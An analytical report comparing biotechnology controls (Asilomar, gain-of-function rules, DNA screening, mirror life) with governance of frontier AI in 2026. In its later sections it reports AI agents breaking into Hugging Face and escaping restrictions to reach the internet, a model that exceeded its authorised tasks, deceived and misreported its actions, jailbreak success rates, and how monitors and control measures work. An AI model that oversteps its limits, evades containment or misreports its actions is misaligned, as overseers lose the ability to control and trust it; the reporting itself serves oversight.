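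Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* credits the meeting with setting guardrails for all later research, though it wrongly places the moratorium after the meeting. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and researchers generally kept to it. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, and the technique was soon used to make human insulin for diabetics.

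Later experience suggests that most of the hazards people feared never existed, so Asilomar is weak evidence that the rules prevented a disaster. It is better evidence that scientists can agree to stop for a while and then restart under rules. It also shows the value of rules that can be corrected, since the NIH could loosen its guidelines step by step once they looked too strict.

Conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers were few, many of them knew one another, and most relied on public grants. Hardly any industry existed to resist. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded in 1976, and one of its founders, Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter. The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

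### The long dispute over gain-of-function research

Experiments that let bird flu pass between ferrets became public in 2011, and scientists have disagreed about such work since. Supporters claimed it helped them understand how influenza adapts to new hosts, develop vaccines and recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Opponents replied that it did little for vaccines, and that laboratories sequence wild samples too slowly to give warning. They added that a mutation's effect depends on the virus's other genes, so a finding in one strain may not hold in another.

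In October 2014, after a series of accidents in American government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. Officials later exempted some projects. In December 2017 they replaced the pause with a case-by-case review, though scientists were no closer to agreeing on which experiments were worth the risk.

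The Covid-19 pandemic then made the subject far more political, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy.

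The United States Government (2026) issued its replacement policy on 20 July 2026, after more than 14 months. The policy bars federal funding for research that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An independent body will review doubtful cases, and agencies may fund those it finds fall outside the definition. A researcher or institution that fails to report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

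Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the older American rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while the new policy potentially covers any biological agent. This fixes a flaw in the older rules, since nobody can list an organism that does not exist yet. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomed the change for roughly that reason in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

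The policy's drawback is its vagueness. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, believes it could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will frighten scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. The suspensions under the 2025 order lend her view some support, since they stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

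The policy also has large gaps. It works mostly through federal funding, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes how officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. Agencies have yet to write their detailed guidance. The policy's text gives them 180 days to do so, although several press accounts say 120.

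According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*, the new policy replaces frameworks from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. A government can impose a funding rule quickly because it needs no new law, but for the same reason the next government can drop it. American scientists have therefore worked under a series of provisional rules, none of which has lasted long enough for anyone to learn much about how well it works. The underlying difficulty is that experiments that might reveal how a virus becomes dangerous can also produce a dangerous virus.

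### Checking orders for DNA

Another kind of control applies to purchases of DNA rather than to experiments. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. In 2002 researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, so biologists knew early on that an order for DNA could be as dangerous as a sample of a virus. A company can compare each order with the DNA of known dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is.

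Leading suppliers adopted common screening standards in 2009, and the American government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it set requirements for where recipients of federal research money could obtain synthetic DNA. The order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace these requirements and required them to plan for screening in privately funded work.

Screening DNA orders has a great advantage over the gain-of-function rules, because nearly all customers get their DNA as before and nobody has to decide whether their research is worthwhile. But it works best against threats that biologists already know. Like other protection against catastrophe, it also has a free-rider problem. A supplier that skips the checks saves money, and a determined buyer needs to find only one such supplier.

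A buyer of DNA also needs laboratory skill to do harm, and many people fear that AI will supply it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether it does. All 153 participants had little laboratory experience and could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the best AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted, without being taught how, harmless tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus.

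Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI made things worse. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they failed, but no single task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because manual work is easier to learn by watching.

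The trial was too small for such a difficult challenge. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Success was so rare that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. The trial also differed from a real attempt because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

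The models Hong and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific training did significantly better with AI. Hong and colleagues note that most public studies of this kind have tested written plans or searches for information, which chatbots can help with more easily than laboratory work. Their own result is fairly good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. But we can infer little from it about the systems of late 2026, and anyone who relies on missing skills as a safeguard should not be much reassured by it.

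### Mirror life

With mirror life there is no organism for a DNA supplier to recognise and hardly any research to suspend.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Cells build DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. Handedness matters because how the body's molecules interact depends largely on their shape, so a molecule's mirror image may not fit where the original does. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but cannot digest it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

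Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, and some could become valuable drugs. Enzymes in the body have trouble breaking them down, so they last longer, and they provoke less of an immune reaction. Unlike these molecules, a mirror bacterium could reproduce. Evolution has never produced one, because it would have to reverse all of an organism's handed molecules at once, so no living species has had to defend itself against mirror bacteria.

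*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) explained why the traits that make mirror molecules useful could make a whole mirror organism disastrous. To respond fully to an infection, the human immune system has to recognise the invader, cut up its proteins and show the pieces to other cells. Mirror proteins resist the cutting, and in experiments they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host, even without the special adaptations that most pathogens need. Plants and other animals seem to have similar weaknesses, though biologists have studied these less.

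Outside the body, viruses infect bacteria, other microbes eat them, and competitors poison them with antibiotics. These attacks also depend largely on handedness. A mirror bacterium would have trouble finding food, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it, but some nutrients have no handedness. With few enemies, it might spread like an invasive species and repeatedly expose people, animals and crops to infection. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of all plant and animal species, including humans.

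They did not think safeguards would solve the problem. Scientists could try to make the bacterium depend on a substance that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and somebody else could later make a version without it. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could distribute them throughout the world's ecosystems.

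Most of the 38 authors had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala was one of four lead researchers on a major American grant for work on mirror cells. Scientists seldom gain by arguing against their own field, so their warning deserves more weight than the same warning from outsiders, though they could still be mistaken about the biology.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They asked funders to refuse such projects and proposed controls on a few steps that come shortly before the creation of a living cell. They also suggested monitoring purchases of some mirror components, much as companies screen orders for ordinary DNA. Their proposals would place no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules or most research on synthetic cells.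 They wanted anyone trying to create a mirror organism to still face several difficult and expensive steps.

#### How strong the case is

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the case that one would be dangerous rests on inference from molecules and ordinary microbes. To cause the worst outcome, the organism must find enough food, survive outdoors, enter many kinds of host and do serious damage there. Each step is plausible, but all are necessary. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, British government advisers have pointed out that reversed handedness might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also impair some of the ways bacteria infect cells. This possible impairment is the best scientific objection, and research on isolated mirror molecules could partly test it without anyone building an organism.

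The case for restraint holds despite much of this doubt because society would lose little by not making mirror bacteria. They might be a convenient way to manufacture mirror drugs, but chemists can make such molecules by other means. If the warning is right and scientists ignore it, the harm may be irreversible.

Another objection is that restrictions could spread to useful work. Adamala and colleagues tried to prevent this by proposing to restrict only work close to creating the organism itself, but advances in mirror chemistry may still unintentionally bring its creation closer. 虎嗅网 reports that scientists remain divided about a formal ban. The warning might also attract people who want a weapon. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research institute RAND, think that someone might pursue mirror life because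 they believe it could be a controllable weapon or because they reject the scientific concerns. They still favour openness because the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work.

#### What has happened since the warning

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and the National University of Singapore hosted another conference on 28 September 2026. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the original paper, says that "pretty much everyone" agrees mirror life is a very bad idea. A signatory may overestimate the agreement, so support from elsewhere is stronger evidence. Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out* discusses a June 2026 article by the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, whom Wain-Hobson has often criticised for defending gain-of-function research.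 They too concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms, so people who disagree bitterly about influenza experiments agree about this.

Official bodies have been slower to act. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that mirror cells might spread with catastrophic results, kz24.news reports. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms, though only in one sentence of a footnote. By September no government had passed a law against creating them.

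Kalra and colleagues argue that waiting for a warning sign would be useless, because the first successful experiment could make defence impossible. They want the United States to begin work on laws and treaties now, since both take years. They also want China involved from the start, because they fear that an agreement among American allies alone could start the race it was meant to prevent.

There should be time for this. Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the capability was probably at least a decade away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, gave a similar estimate but warned that a determined effort could achieve it sooner.

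According to Mint, the informal moratorium has held so far. That is encouraging, but two years is a weak test because nobody could have built the organism in that time anyway. The moratorium will face a stronger test when the remaining steps are cheap and a researcher can expect to finish the work within one grant.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Mint attributes the restraint over mirror life to five conditions. Scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had staked its position on developing it first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. It adds that research might have continued if any of the five had been missing, but one case cannot establish that. The biologists of 1974 paused their work even though they did not agree that the harm would be uncontainable,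 though they paused only until they had rules.

The main differences between the cases look roughly like this:

| | Number of actors | Commercial pressure | Agreement on the danger | Can people separate the hazard from the useful product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few laboratories | Little | Wide agreement that the risk was unknown | Partly, through containment |
| Gain-of-function research | Many laboratories | Little | Bitterly divided | Often not |
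| DNA orders | Many buyers, fewer suppliers | Moderate | Wide for known pathogens | Usually, by checking each order |
| Mirror life | Very few laboratories | Almost none | Wide, with some doubts | Mostly yes |
| Frontier AI | Few leading companies, many followers | Very strong | Divided | Mostly no |

Far fewer organisations can train a frontier AI model than can run a virology laboratory, and their data centres are hard to hide. If only the number of actors mattered, a pause on frontier AI might be easier to arrange than one on influenza experiments. But open models have followed the leading ones within months, so a small group of companies can control the frontier for only a short time.

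The two cases differ much more in commercial pressure. Adamala could abandon mirror cells and still use most of her skills in related research. An AI company that abandoned frontier models would give up its main product while still owing money for data centres. But the gain-of-function dispute shows that removing the profit motive would not settle everything. Virologists have little money at stake in those experiments, yet many defend the work because they believe it saves lives, and careers and reputations depend on it.

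Researchers agree less about the danger of AI than about the danger of mirror life. Many AI researchers give alarming odds of catastrophe when surveyed, but some prominent ones reject the whole scenario. AI researchers also disagree about what would count as evidence. In the mirror-life debate, immunologists could examine a specific claim about how the body recognises proteins, and many sceptics changed their minds. AI researchers have no equally specific claim that most of them would accept as decisive.

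The last difference is the hardest to overcome. A mirror protein is useful without being alive, so a country can ban mirror bacteria, which hardly anyone would miss, and keep most of the benefits. The abilities that make an AI agent worth buying, such as planning, writing software and working for hours without supervision, would also make wrong values dangerous. Developers can separate the usefulness from the danger to some extent by limiting an agent's permissions or giving it tasks with a natural end, but customers will notice that the agent does less.

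Researchers can study faulty values in weak AI systems, deliberately plant them and test remedies, and a developer can usually retrain a model that is still under its control. By contrast, nobody can safely make a slightly dangerous mirror bacterium to see how it behaves in a forest. It therefore makes sense to refuse to build mirror life. Asilomar is the closer model for AI, because its participants wanted the technology and matched their precautions to the estimated risk. But the comparison is limited, because a capable AI system with the wrong values might notice that it was contained and plan a way out, which the weakened bacteria of 1975 could not do.

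## How rules and agreements can change AI before the next systems exist

The biologists at Asilomar wrote rules for a technique that almost no companies depended on yet. But rules for AI have to apply to companies with products to sell, and to prevent harm they have to take effect before the next system is finished. Governments could ban a kind of system, and funders could help develop protections sooner. Companies can commit to safeguards in advance or delay their own projects, and legislatures can require them to do either.

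### Banning a weapon before armies adopt it

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons that blind people permanently. The ban, a protocol to the United Nations convention on inhumane conventional weapons, took effect in 1998. It is one of very few cases in which states have banned a weapon of real military interest before armies adopted it.

Blinding laser weapons were nearly ready. Norinco, a Chinese arms manufacturer, was advertising a portable one that year, and the United States had several laser programmes. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then spent years gathering medical and military evidence. The Pentagon resisted a ban until it changed its policy in September 1995.

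The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as sight worse than 20/200 on an ordinary eye test. Someone with 20/200 sight has to stand 20 feet away to see what a healthy eye sees at 200. Armies could keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if one of these blinded somebody by accident. They could also keep lasers that only dazzle.

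The protocol banning blinding lasers succeeded largely because armies gave up only one use of lasers, kept the valuable ones, and had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. A cheap, portable weapon would soon have spread, so any country that introduced it could expect its own soldiers to face it. Many people also found deliberate blinding repugnant. The protocol provides for no inspectors, and states seem to have complied anyway. But few governments wanted the weapon badly, so their compliance is only modest evidence of what a ban can do.

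Some people want a similar ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, collected signatures for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a prohibition that lasts until the public strongly supports building superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

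Defining what such a ban should cover is much harder. A doctor can measure blindness with an eye chart, but nobody can point to a superintelligence before someone has built one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, proposed limiting computation instead. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Inspectors could check this because large runs need large data centres. But companies passed that limit years ago, so the treaty would outlaw new models trained with as much computation as many already in use. The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved.

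Another difference is that armies could do without blinding lasers, while companies and governments expect enormous advantages from more capable AI. An AI ban would therefore need inspectors, even though the laser ban had none.

A ban on superintelligence would have one advantage over the laser protocol, though. Countries that joined the protocol agreed to spare their enemies' soldiers, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong values would endanger the country that built it. A government that believed in this danger would have a selfish reason not to build one, whatever its rivals did. The main obstacle is that few governments are convinced of the danger.

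### Building the protection first

Bostrom suggested a less drastic approach in 2002. Even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology, people may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many countries could build them. Researchers now call this approach differential technology development. It means delaying risky technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first.

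Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They wanted to speed up technologies that make a risky one safer, defend against it or replace it. They cite low-emission energy as a replacement that governments have deliberately promoted. They thought the principle could still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

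The risk depends on how long a danger exists before the protection against it is ready. Suppose AI systems will be able to break into most computer networks in two years, but defenders need three years to repair those networks. The networks will be exposed for a year. Delaying both the attacks and the repairs by a year would not shorten that period, but delaying the attacks by six months and finishing the repairs six months sooner would eliminate it.

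OpenAI has tried something like this with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In one test it discovered and used two such flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. The company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced security abilities, and planned to include more people working on defence. This gives defenders a head start, but only until a rival releases a comparable model with fewer restrictions.

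Protective and dangerous research are often hard to separate. Knowing about a flaw in a program helps a defender repair it, but would also help someone attack it. Researchers developed training on human preferences partly as safety work, because it let them teach AI systems aims that are hard to write as a formula. The same method then made chatbots far more useful, which helped start the commercial AI race.

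The overlap is not complete, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Monitoring doesn't make a model better at science or programming, so companies have less commercial reason to pay for it. Such work can still speed up development indirectly, as when OpenAI restarted its largest training run once the new controls were in place.

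Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

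Anthropic's recent models have arrived two to three months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore largely stop a model from helping to build its immediate successor, while a 14-day wait covers only about a fifth of that interval. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and which as capability research (techtrenches.dev). It could make the rule stricter by treating work that serves both purposes as capability research, as it already does when reporting its computing use.

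### Promises that depend on test results

Since 2023, leading AI companies have published frameworks that promise particular safeguards once a model reaches particular abilities. This is a sensible way to address the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody has to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, because the safeguards are required only when tests detect it, and the company chooses them before it has a finished product to defend.

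Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability must have adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development. In computer security, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

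In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model that month. The framework had led OpenAI to restrict its own work before Astra was known to have harmed anybody.

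It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with attacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% of attempts got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI has other filters behind them. OpenAI also recreated the circumstances in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra did so in none.

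The AI Security Institute, a British government body, got a much less reassuring result when it found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results could be accurate, because the tests were different. But OpenAI decides which tests count under its framework, and its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group.

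A company can also change its promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

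A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone while its rivals continue, less careful developers may end up with the most advanced systems. But competition was the main reason for having a pledge, and rivals in this industry are usually close, so a pledge that lapses when they are close gives little protection.

Later that year Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a new model even though no pledge required it to. This suggests that the intentions of a company's current leaders can matter more than its written policy. It doesn't show what those leaders, or their successors, would do if safety required a delay of two years.

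#### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that a company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a system with the right values if its abilities far exceeded what they could understand.

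They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It comes from the same penalty that developers use in pretraining:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

If a model always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing at random among four tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

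Developers can calculate perplexity during training, before they have built any product around the model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while staying within the limit. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because these depend on the company's internal code. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

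One proposal would base the first limit on whether people can monitor what the models are doing, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable. This ability to monitor models is closer to the real concern than perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A company could set the test now for models it has not yet trained, and stop when monitors began to miss too much.

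### Stopping training or withholding a model

When a company stops training, it delays the new abilities and habits the next system would gain and prevents accidents during training. If it instead withholds a finished model, customers cannot use the model, but staff may still use it to build a successor, it may escape its restrictions, and someone may steal its weights. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

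Withholding has an advantage of its own, which is that the company can test the actual system and does not have to guess how it will behave. The two leading companies used both methods in the second half of 2026:

| What the company held back | Training or release | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest run until 28 August | Training | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
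| OpenAI: parts of the work on GPT-6 Astra | Both | Tests suggested a Critical ability |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, until 1 October | Training, and some use | An agent in training had reached the internet |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Release | Tests found that it exceeded its authority and misreported its actions |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Training | No incident, according to Amodei |

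The first of these pauses came after a missed warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. They decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts. The break-in followed in July. Stopping one test in June would have been far less disruptive than the two-week pause OpenAI later chose.

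After the break-in, OpenAI made it harder to dismiss such a warning. Staff are now supposed to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. On 20 September an agent that should have been offline got round its restrictions and used a public chatbot. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. If the alarm was highest-priority, they took far longer than the new rule allowed.

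OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, the company resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October without access to the live internet. This restriction keeps models from learning useful skills by browsing, but it does not depend on their having good values. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from there to customers.

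#### The model that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company rejecting a finished model because of how it behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. These are small examples of wrong values, and OpenAI found them before any customer depended on the model.

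Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that customers want an agent that keeps going when a task gets difficult, but that the same persistence can make it carry on when it should stop and ask permission. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy" and then had to decide how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in return.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. The rejection delayed OpenAI by less than two months. This fits the view that individual models are easy to replace, and it makes rejecting a model much easier for a company than stopping frontier development. Outside testers could check whether the delay produced a better-behaved model by giving both versions the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

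According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model was also the first that OpenAI released publicly with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. But filters on customers' requests can do little about the danger of faster AI development if the most important user is OpenAI itself.

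#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

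The timing is useful because pretraining is expensive to repeat and can leave habits that later training does not remove. Anthropic appears to be using the time to work on safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company has dealt with over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time.

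techtrenches.dev objects that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the plan, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the delay ends. Its products kept appearing too, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog nevertheless accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An independent evaluator could settle the rest by confirming the dates and the standard that Anthropic had set for resuming.

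OpenAI's two broad pauses in training came after an agent had escaped. The other three decisions came before the system in question was known to have done harm, although Anthropic had already disclosed that its own models had taken unintended actions against outside organisations. The companies therefore responded to both tests and accidents, and the accidents were recoverable. All these delays lasted weeks or a few months, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a danger that took years to solve.

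### What the law can reach

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power over advanced models than the voluntary frameworks do. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can begin before the model is finished. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

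Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

A developer that wants European customers therefore has a reason to plan for safety before training starts. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. It puts much weaker limits on a model that a company keeps in its own laboratory, where AI systems now help build their successors. The Commission also cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

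Lotz notes that in the United States the states have led so far, including California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. From January 2027, New York will require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so publicity from a violation would probably hurt it more than the fine.

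Disclosure laws work indirectly, by making a company publish its safety plan so that outsiders can notice if it breaks the plan or quietly weakens it. But the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its own decisions. He worries that any company could satisfy such a law with a document that has little influence on what the company does.

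In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a federal law that goes further. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of any model that was too dangerous. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. Of all these proposals, a required assessment before training would affect unbuilt systems most directly, provided somebody could refuse permission to train.

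Amodei thinks states should remain free to adopt stronger rules. Others want a single federal standard that overrides state laws, which would be simpler for companies. In Collingridge's terms, several sets of rules are easier to correct than one, because legislators can compare how they work. But complying with several sets is more expensive, which is harder on a small developer than on Anthropic.

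### Agreements without enforcement

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

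On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, which it presented as fulfilling the accord. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, and whether monitors would detect a model's attempt to do so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

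Altman had earlier promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi argues that these agreements fall short of that promise. Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Still, evaluators present during training can see faults that testers of a finished model would miss, and their findings could change the next training run if OpenAI acts on them.

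The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could keep either country from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. It doesn't change how they train their models, but officials who already share accident reports may find it easier to negotiate limits later.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks companies and governments need to go much further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, while diplomats try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to continue, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

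Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long the technical problem will take to solve. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that good choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland expects that many years of slower progress will be necessary. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With that lead, the United States could take a few extra months for safety work on its own, but taking ten years would require an agreement with China.

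### The case against early rules

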